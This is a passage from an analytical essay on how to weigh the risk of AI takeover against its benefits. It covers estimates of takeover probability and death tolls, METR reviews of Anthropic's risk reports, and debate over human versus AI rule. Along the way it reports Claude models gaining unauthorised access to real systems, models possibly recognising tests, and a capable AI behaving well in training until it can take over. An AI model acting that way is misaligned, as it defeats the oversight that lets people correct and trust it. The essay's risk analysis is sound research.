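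Forecasters seldom ask for such pairs. The MIT and Queensland figures and Williams's estimate each cover one side of a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) comes closer. It describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week and estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. But the difference between the fast and slow forecasts might exaggerate what a slowdown policy could achieve. AI might advance slowly because powerful systems are very hard to build, and a government order wouldn't make them any harder to build.

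Asking about policy doesn't reveal *p* either, because each answer combines a view of the risk with a view of the stakes. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Whether any number is good enough for policy

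Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can explain an estimate of existential risk from AI in a way that would convince a sceptic.

Past frequencies can justify a probability when similar events have happened many times. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of comparison group might change the result by 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

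A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The course of AI depends on technical progress and government decisions, and no comparable theory exists for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if their estimates were right, they wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

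That leaves expert judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see speculation rather than special knowledge in the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down, such as that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Superforecasters have good records mainly on politics and economics, and that skill may not carry over to an event unlike any they have predicted before.

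They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two predict separate sets of events, ranging from nearly impossible to nearly certain, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scores better under a common scoring rule. This example exaggerates the problem, because roughly a thousand questions are enough if both forecasters answer the same ones and every event has a true chance below 1%. Their point about the transfer of skill is stronger, because success on a thousand questions about floods and coups might not carry over to AI.

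Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and because a high estimate signals commitment to the cause in some circles. Some estimates may also be too low. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. It is unclear whether they were less worried because they didn't know the arguments or hadn't studied the arguments because they weren't worried.

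A common reply to this kind of scepticism is that a government that refuses to estimate *p* still has to choose a policy, and any choice implies a range for *p*. If the stakes ratio is 9, the government is acting as if *p* were below 10% if it lets development continue, and above 10% if it stops it.

The reply is right that a government can't avoid the decision. But the government's choice implies only which side of the break-even probability *p* is on, and only if the government is comparing expected values. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a burden-of-proof rule, under which the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A jury can likewise follow a burden-of-proof rule and acquit a defendant who is probably guilty.

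Going ahead with AI development also imposes a risk on people who reasonably object to it. Anyone who applies a burden-of-proof rule needs a reason to treat development as the default, and the lack of a reliable *p* doesn't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers objected that, given the uncertainty, they can't be confident of this either. They could answer that it is sometimes clear whether a policy raises or lowers a risk even when it is unclear how large the risk is, but they would still have to show that this is true of restrictions on AI development.

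Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out using the figures as measurements, but it doesn't show that *p* is small or that a government should act as if it were. They recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

### What tests of present systems add

Some evidence comes from existing AI systems. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, a security blog's commentary, notes that Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

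METR, an independent group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

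METR had given a similar verdict on earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), again partly because their capabilities were limited. This reason for confidence gets weaker as AI improves, because a stronger model might keep an earlier model's good alignment but won't keep its lack of ability. The limits are also getting harder to establish. In June 2026, METR tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

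If AI speeds up AI research, present systems could stop being a good guide to future ones sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

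A risk described only as "low" also can't be compared with a break-even probability. A 1% risk is low enough to go ahead if the break-even probability is 10%, but more than three times too high if it is 0.28%, as in one of the economic models.

Incidents provide a different kind of evidence. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is some evidence that such behaviour is rare in the tests and training that Anthropic searched. But the search may have missed other serious cases, since an earlier search had missed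 one of the four incidents and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the new one.

### Why the absence of a takeover says little about stronger AI

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence that the model was safe. This inference is sound for Claude Opus 4.6 but much harder to extend to AI in general.

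A few years without a takeover put only a loose upper limit on its probability, even for systems like those already in use. If the chance of takeover were 8% a month, humanity would still get through three years without one about 5% of the time. Three years without a takeover therefore rule out only monthly chances above 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be confident that present systems are much safer than that, we have to know what they can't do.

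For more capable systems, the effect depends on how danger grows with ability, as Bayes' rule shows. We multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by how likely the hypothesis made what we observed, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. The starting probabilities here are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of no takeover so far | After |
|---|---|---|---|
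| AI stays controllable at every level of ability | 50% | 100% | 55.6% |
| AI is already dangerous | 20% | 50% | 11.1% |
| AI becomes dangerous only at a much higher level | 30% | 100% | 33.3% |

The products are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 0.90, and dividing each by 0.90 gives the last column. The good record almost halves the chance that systems like today's take over during another period of the same length, from 10% (20% × 50%) to 5.6% (11.1% × 50%).

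Now suppose that much more capable systems would have a 40% chance of taking over if either of the last two hypotheses is true. Before the observation, the risk from those systems was 50% × 40% = 20%. Afterwards it is 44.4% × 40%, or 17.8%. However long today's systems ran without a takeover, this risk could never fall below 15%, because a good record with weak systems is not evidence against the hypothesis that only strong ones are dangerous. The observation raises the probability of that hypothesis from 30% to 33.3%.

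The record would be more informative if danger grew gradually, because weaker systems should then make clumsy attempts at takeover before stronger ones succeed. A thorough search that found no such attempts would then be reassuring about the next generation too. One limitation Anthropic lists in its *Risk Report* is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case a model might behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

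A person can be satisfied with present AI and still be alarmed about future AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. A forecast of more than 10% within a decade doesn't contradict that judgement, because most of the AI it covers doesn't exist yet.

### The range that remains, and what would narrow it

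If going ahead means continuing at full speed until about the middle of the century, *p* could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 50%. The expert panel's 2% for any AI catastrophe by 2050 is near the bottom of this range, as is the 1.5% chance of takeover by 2100 that the superforecasters' median implies. Hubinger's estimate, converted in the same way, is near the top. Some serious people give estimates above or below this range, and no test has shown them to be wrong. The limits therefore reflect a judgement about which estimates deserve weight and are not a statistical confidence interval.

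If the probability of takeover could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the comparison between going ahead and holding back is inconclusive for every stakes ratio between 1 and 99. Bostrom's 97% threshold for choosing between launching now and never launching is well above this range. The thresholds from the life-expectancy and economic models, which run from 16% to 45%, fall inside it.

Researchers could easily improve surveys by asking each panel member for the chance of a takeover, as distinct from extinction, by 2050 under two described policies. The answers would still be guesses, but they would address the quantity that the decision depends on. The same people could also predict outcomes that will be known within a year or two, such as how often AI agents evade their monitors. If the worried and the sceptical members made different predictions, the results would favour one side. Narayanan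 and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction but accept forecasts of nearer milestones because people can check them.

Evidence from tests would be more useful if more people could see it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. One way to find out how informative a good result is would be to train a model to be secretly misaligned and see whether testers who don't know this can detect it. If they usually fail, a clean result for an ordinary model should hardly change anyone's *p*.

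Such tests would also have to cover every leading developer, since a takeover could start at any of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Chinese developers did not take part.

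## Arguments and experiments about how bad a takeover would be

The loss *L* is an average over different outcomes. After a takeover, AI systems might kill everyone, keep people alive without any say over the future, or fill that future with suffering. Someone who sets *L* by considering only extinction assumes that a takeover would certainly cause it.

### How many people would die

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people.

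The largest danger is industrial expansion. An AI with total power and no reason to spare humans would probably kill them as a by-product of growth, for instance by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere for materials. But Greenblatt thinks sparing them would delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough. The AI might acquire that preference in training, or it might expect to trade with others, such as aliens, who would reward it for keeping humans alive.

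Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI would have at least a weak motive to protect people at 85%, and the chance that this motive would fail to protect them at about 15%. It could fail if the AI were too impatient to accept a month's delay, if several AIs were racing each other to expand, or if the AI neglected such a minor goal. The result is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

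Killing people might also make a takeover easier or help the AI keep power. If expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, Greenblatt expects the AI to kill about 25% of people on average for these reasons, with a 5% chance of extinction. Finally, the AI might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which adds a 4% chance of extinction. The three extinction figures add up to 24%, close to Greenblatt's overall 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

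Weaker AI systems would probably have to kill more people to take over. An early takeover attempt may therefore be less likely to succeed but deadlier if it does. If the loss *L* is highest where the probability *p* is lowest, multiplying their averages overstates the expected loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%.

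A participant in the forum discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* accepts that an AI might care slightly about humans but doubts that this would save anyone. The AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, and giving a little to each could take more than it was willing to spare. Or it might use every block of resources for whatever it valued most, and human survival might never come first. Greenblatt replied by estimating a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something as bad to them, from about 25% to 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction from 15% to about 25%. Much of this change came from uncertainty about what should count as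 extinction.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the argument about trade, which is the hardest part to test because it involves bargains with beings nobody has met. Without trade, a 35% chance of caring multiplied by an 85% chance that caring works gives only about 30%, so expansion would probably kill most people.

Humans might also survive because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a hostile superintelligence that can either trade with people or rob them. If people can flee, taking everything would reduce what there is to take later, so the AI takes only part. If people can threaten to produce no more than they need to live, a patient AI does better by paying in advance for what they make. People fare badly if several conditions coincide, including that they have nowhere to flee. They would also lose this protection if the AI had no use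 for anything they produce.

### What survival does to the break-even probability

How much these figures reduce *L* depends on why a takeover is bad. Suppose a takeover that killed everyone would be nine times as bad as a safe success would be good, so the break-even probability *p\** is 10%. The table replaces the assumption that everyone dies with Greenblatt's original estimates.

| What makes a takeover bad | Stakes ratio if everyone dies | Stakes ratio with Greenblatt's figures | New *p\** |
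|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths of people now alive | 9 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Only the end of the human species | 9 | 2.25 | 31% |
| Only the loss of human control over the future | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| One third deaths, two thirds loss of control | 9 | 7.5 | 12% |

All four rows give no weight to the lives of the AI systems themselves, which is a separate moral question.

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, whether a takeover kills 25% or 90% of humanity should make little difference to people's decisions, since humans would lose control either way and the future would probably be much worse. That is right for someone who cares mainly about control, but for someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, raising the death toll from 25% to 90% lowers *p\** from 31% to 11%.

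"Survival" might also mean that the AI keeps people in a shelter on a ruined planet, or scans their brains and runs them as digital copies. Greenblatt doesn't count copying as death if the person would accept it on reflection. The critic in the forum discussion expected an AI to prefer stored or digital humans, partly because it could trade them to a wider range of buyers. If the critic is right, the estimated death toll depends heavily on whether copying people without their consent counts as killing them.

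### When humans seize power instead

Even if the world avoids an AI takeover, it may still lose its freedom to people who control AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that better alignment can make this more likely. A misaligned AI far more capable than humans would have a reason to seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. An AI aligned in the narrow sense of trying to do what its operators want would instead give them the means to dominate everyone else. Misuse on this scale requires some success at alignment, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that ignores instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a dictator who builds an army and police force of robots that obey every order.

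Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma, because some kinds of alignment might avoid both dangers. An AI aligned with everyone's interests, for example, would have no outsiders to sacrifice. But they think many present techniques increase the risk of misuse. Training a model on human ratings makes it more helpful to all users, including malicious ones, and developers can use the same methods to overwrite earlier safety training. A highly independent AI might refuse to serve a tyrant, but safety researchers often want AI that lets people correct its goals, and whoever controls such an AI could change those goals to serve bad ends.

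Powerful AI in a few hands would not necessarily lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

The formula assumes that going ahead without an AI takeover leads to a safe success, so the possibility of misuse lowers the break-even probability. Suppose the stakes ratio is 9, and humans seize power in 10% of the futures without an AI takeover. Suppose also that holding back would prevent this. If a human seizure of power is as bad as an AI takeover, the average value of going ahead without an AI takeover is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so going ahead isn't worth any chance of AI takeover. If it is half as bad, the average is 0.45, and *p\** is 0.45 / 9.45, or about 5%.

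### Would human rulers be worse than AI rulers?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI models for being kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

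Davidson accepts that comparing an average human with an average AI is not enough, since the humans or AIs that seize power are probably worse than average. This selection could affect AIs more, because their values are harder to predict. Suppose the average human scores 0 on a scale of moral values, where higher is better, and the average AI scores 1, but AI scores are spread three times as widely (bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 3). If only those below −1 seize power, the AIs that do so score −2.8 on average and the humans −1.5, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

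Davidson gives two reasons why the selection may be less damaging than this for AI. A takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to teach the AI to accept human control, and its other values might still be good. Human usurpers are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and may seek revenge or enjoy cruelty, while an AI would have little reason to do either. An AI clever enough to take over would also make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although the human could avoid many of them by following AI advice.

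In the forum discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the argument works only if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, he argued, an AI that takes over probably has bad values in other respects too. Davidson concedes that future models may learn mostly from automatic rewards for completing tasks, which encourage productivity more than kindness. Another commenter objected that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards until the AI has a chance to take over. Present models' good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how a future AI would behave after taking over.

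Commenters also disagreed about whether a human ruler would cause extinction and whether humanity could recover from his rule. Some argued that hardly anyone wants all other humans dead, and that even a tyrant who wants to be feared needs people to fear him. Others thought a tyrant with advanced AI might find artificial companions more agreeable and kill most of the population. Some also argued that a human ruler might die or have a change of heart, which would give later generations a chance to recover. Davidson's supporters answered that such a ruler would ask the AI how to stay in power, and perhaps how to live forever.

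These arguments don't establish whether human or AI rule would be the worse disaster. Human rule seems more likely to leave survivors and some hope of recovery, but also more likely to bring deliberate cruelty. Nobody has good evidence about how large either difference is.

### What treating the two disasters as equal does

Suppose a developer can choose between two designs for a powerful AI. The obedient design follows its operators' orders and carries a 4% chance of AI takeover and a 9% chance that humans use it to seize power. The independent design refuses orders it judges harmful, and carries a 10% chance of AI takeover and a 5% chance that humans use it to seize power. The table gives the expected loss from each design, with the loss from an AI takeover set at 100.

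| Seizure of power by humans is | Obedient design | Independent design | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as an AI takeover | 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | Obedient |
| Equally bad | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Obedient |
| Twice as bad | 4 + 18 = 22 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Independent |

The independent design raises the chance of an AI takeover by six percentage points and lowers the chance of a human takeover by four. By the two-catastrophe test, it is better than the obedient design only if a human takeover is more than 1.5 times (6/4) as bad as an AI takeover. The arguments about human and AI rulers allow ratios above and below 1.5, so the comparison is inconclusive. Treating the two takeovers as equally bad selects the obedient design only because it sets the ratio to 1.

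The two disasters would not be equally bad even if we accepted the equal-disvalue assumption, because one might kill everyone and the other would probably leave many people alive under a tyrant.

The ratio doesn't matter for a measure that lowers both risks and has few drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such measures "uniform improvements", and suggest reducing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before a release, and making companies liable for harm. More funding for alignment research may not qualify, because it could make misuse easier. Publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) also has mixed effects. Independent researchers could study the model and control of it would be less concentrated, but more people could misuse it.

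### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures may be worse than no future at all. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The paper starts with individuals, citing a study in which a majority of severely ill hospital patients judged some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube, to be worse than death. If a happy life counts as +1, a miserable one as −1 and an empty world as 0, a world with more miserable lives than happy ones is worse than an empty one.

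A superintelligence could cause such suffering without being cruel. It might build huge numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control their behaviour. It might also simulate conscious people to study them, then delete them. The likelihood of this depends partly on which kinds of program can suffer, which nobody knows.

A superintelligence could also prevent suffering. In a world without a central authority, competition might favour miserable minds if they were more productive, and people might use new technology to punish their enemies for ever. A superintelligence that controlled the world and cared about suffering could stop both. Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful view, that people allow cruelty mostly because it is convenient. For instance, factory farming might end if meat grown from cells became cheaper.

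These possibilities can change the sign of part of *L*. Suppose a future under human control would contain nine happy lives for every miserable one. If happiness and misery count equally, every ten lives are worth +8, and extinction would be a great loss. If preventing one miserable life matters as much as creating ten happy ones, the same ten lives are worth −1, and extinction would be a slight benefit. The forecast is the same in both cases. The second set of values also makes a takeover that creates suffering minds far worse than extinction, so *L* as a whole could be very large or even negative.

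Someone who sees no value in creating happy people would usually still count the deaths of people now alive as a loss. Sotala and Gloor note that such a person can think it bad to kill people who want to live. They don't recommend accepting extinction to avoid suffering, and they propose that people with different values work together on measures that reduce one of these risks without increasing the other.

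### Do people judge extinction uniquely bad?

Many philosophers who work on extinction consider it far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors, because it also destroys humanity's future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether the public agrees, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Participants who chose the second difference were judging extinction to be uniquely bad.

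The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterilisation. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

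| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People most concerned with existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Ideal future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

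The percentages are the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Among the public, every change of wording raised the share significantly, except sterilisation in the US sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who answer the plain question focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They warn that the answers may not be people's considered views.

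If the death of everyone now alive counts as 1, with each death equally bad, and the additional loss of humanity's future counts as *F*, then the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying is 0.8, and the difference between 80% and 100% dying is 0.2 + *F*. Participants who found the first difference greater therefore valued the lost future at less than 0.6, or 60% of the badness of everyone's death. The others valued it at more than 0.6, but their answers set no upper limit. Their *F* could be 1 or a million, so we can't calculate an average *L* from the survey.

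The questions also don't describe a takeover that people survive. Those survivors might never regain control, whereas survivors of the 80% catastrophe can rebuild. The versions that mention the future describe it as long or ideal, and mentioning the suffering it might contain could push the answers the other way.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 Chinese participants. These figures resemble break-even probabilities, but they are easy to shift. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million people. Their median answer for human extinction was 9.5%,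 compared with 20% for the other participants, but they gave extinction no higher priority than the others did relative to issues such as healthcare and education.

In another experiment, with 568 Americans, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning changed neither the required probability nor the priorities, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. A stated threshold that halves after one extra question is a poor measure of how people value the outcomes.

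Surveys like these can show what people care about and which considerations they overlook when they answer quickly. That matters to anyone who thinks imposing a risk on the world requires the public's consent. But a majority can be wrong about value, so the results can't establish how bad extinction is.

### Which magnitudes research could narrow

Parts of *L* depend on facts that researchers could study now. They could test whether AI models will give up a little of what they were trained to pursue in order to spare people, and whether this tendency survives heavy training on automatic rewards. Engineers could estimate how much keeping the Earth habitable would slow a rapid industrial expansion. Developers could measure how much each alignment technique helps malicious users. Historians could compare how dictatorships ended, although no past dictator had AI to help him stay in power.

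Psychologists have some evidence about life without much power. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which people living in slums reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might expect. But day-to-day feelings depend more than life satisfaction does on needs such as autonomy and respect. An AI that fed and housed everyone might therefore leave people satisfied with their lives but unhappy from day to day.

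Even if everyone agreed on what a takeover would bring, they could still dispute other parts of *L*, such as how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering, whether losing control is bad for people who live comfortably, and whether the absence of future generations is a loss. The answers also affect which research is worth doing. A better estimate of the death toll would be very useful to a government concerned with its living citizens, while one concerned mainly with human control of the future would learn more from studying whether people could ever regain it.

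## Whether a loss counts equally for every population

Two people who agree about whom a takeover would harm, and how badly, can still disagree about the loss *L*, because they may weight some populations' losses differently. The equal-disvalue assumption rules out this disagreement by treating a given harm to one individual as equally bad in every population. Many people find the assumption morally attractive, since a broken leg doesn't hurt less because of a person's nationality or date of birth. It is also practical, because it removes an unknown that nobody knows how to measure.

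### How the assumption can decide the result

Suppose a government must either restrict a population of AI systems or free them. Restricting them harms all *N*ₐ of them for certain. Freeing them spares them, but with probability *p* they then do the same harm to *N*ₕ humans. Let *h* be the badness of the harm to one human, and let *w* be an AI's moral weight, meaning how much the same harm counts when it happens to an AI. Freeing is better when it has the smaller expected harm:

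*p* × *N*ₕ × *h* < *N*ₐ × *w* × *h*.

The *h* cancels, and dividing by *N*ₕ leaves

*p* < *w* × *N*ₐ / *N*ₕ.

The equal-disvalue assumption sets *w* to 1. The decision then depends only on a probability and two head counts, and nobody has to judge how an AI's suffering compares with a human's. With 8 billion humans and 80 billion AIs, the formula gives these results:

| Moral weight of an AI (*w*) | Freeing is better when *p* is |
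|---|---|
| 1 | anything at all |
| 0.05 | below 50% |
| 0.01 | below 10% |
| 0.001 | below 1% |
| 0 | never |

These figures are invented, and *w* may well be zero, because AI systems may have no experiences or interests. But they show that the choice of *w* can determine which policy is better, regardless of the evidence about *p*. Setting *w* to 1 makes freeing the better policy whatever *p* is, and setting it to 0 makes restriction better whenever there is any risk. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the range consistent with surveys and tests about takeover, the comparison is inconclusive for every weight between 0.001 and 0.05.

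The head counts are also uncertain, because one AI model can hold millions of conversations at once and might count as one individual or as millions. If the 80 billion AIs were copies of a single model and together counted as one individual, the calculation would favour freeing them only if that individual were given an enormous weight.

A large enough population can have a large total weight even if each member's weight is small. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers a background population of about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ non-human mammals and weights each by the number of neurons in its cortex. The average weight is only about 0.00035 of a human, but together the mammals count for as much as 2.3 × 10¹⁵ humans, nearly 300,000 times the current human population.

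### Present and future people

Person-affecting and impersonal views disagree mainly about whether failing to exist is a loss, and less about how much future people's losses count. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept that pain in the year 2200 is as bad as pain today, provided that the person who feels it will exist whatever we choose. But they deny that a person who is never born has lost anything, while on an impersonal view the absence of that person's happy life is a loss. Both sides can therefore accept the equal-disvalue assumption, which covers how much a harm counts but not whether failing to exist is a harm.

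A calculation by the writer Matthew Barnett shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If advanced AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. A pause would benefit people now alive only if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasted.

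The result can change if extinction also counts as a loss for people who would otherwise have been born. If *F* is the number of those future lives and *m* is the weight of each, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (8.2 billion + *m* × *F*) lives. This exceeds 680 million when *m* × *F* is above about 60 billion. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a weight of six in a million is enough. But if humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's example, it can expect only about four more centuries. Ten billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, would make about 50 billion lives, just short of the number needed to favor the pause even at full weight. The length of the future can therefore matter as much as the choice between the two moral views.

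A person-affecting view can also give weight to the future. Many people alive today want their grandchildren to live well and their projects to last, so a view that counts people's goals as well as their happiness gives some weight to humanity's survival. How much is unclear. Barnett imagines a choice between two worlds. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and sentient aliens then settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of biological humans takes over. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first. In a separate debate about Bostrom's paper, one critic was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

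People may care a good deal about humanity's survival, but not enough to accept misery and early death for it. As Haggstrom objects, Bostrom's life-expectancy model leaves out this concern, so its threshold is too high for anyone who has it.

### Citizens and foreigners

Governments usually put their own citizens first. This can affect their decisions about AI even if everyone would suffer equally from a takeover.

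Suppose a country has a twentieth of the world's population. A safe success would bring one unit of benefit to each citizen and nothing to anyone else, while a takeover would take one unit from every person on Earth. If the government counts a foreigner's loss *w* times as much as a citizen's, its stakes ratio is 1 + 19*w*, because there are 19 foreigners for every citizen.

| Weight of a foreigner | Stakes ratio *L*/*G* | Break-even probability *p\** |
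|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 26% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

A government that ignored foreigners would therefore accept about ten times as much risk as one that counted them equally. But if the same total benefit were shared equally among everyone in the world, each person would gain a twentieth of a unit. The stakes ratio would then be 20 and the break-even probability 4.8%, however much weight the government gave foreigners. Weighting populations unequally changes the ratio only when a population's share of the losses differs from its share of the gains. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would thus bring a selfish government's threshold closer to an impartial one's.

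Rival governments may also differ in how bad they consider a loss of control. One might have more to lose, care only about its own citizens, or think living under a rival would be almost as bad. The race model of Roussel and colleagues gives both states the same cost of catastrophe, *C*. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, *C* must exceed 1.59 for a state to join a pause and 8.86 for it to pause alone.

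If one state has a *C* of 1 and the other a *C* of 5, the average is 3. Two states that both had a *C* of 3 could keep an agreement to pause if they trusted each other. In the mixed pair, however, the less worried state races whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then does better by racing too. The agreement depends on the lower *C*, so evidence that one government, or the world on average, takes the danger seriously does not show that a pause would hold.

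### Barnett's case against a preference for humans

Humans and AI systems are the hardest pair to compare. Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a hidden preference for humans.

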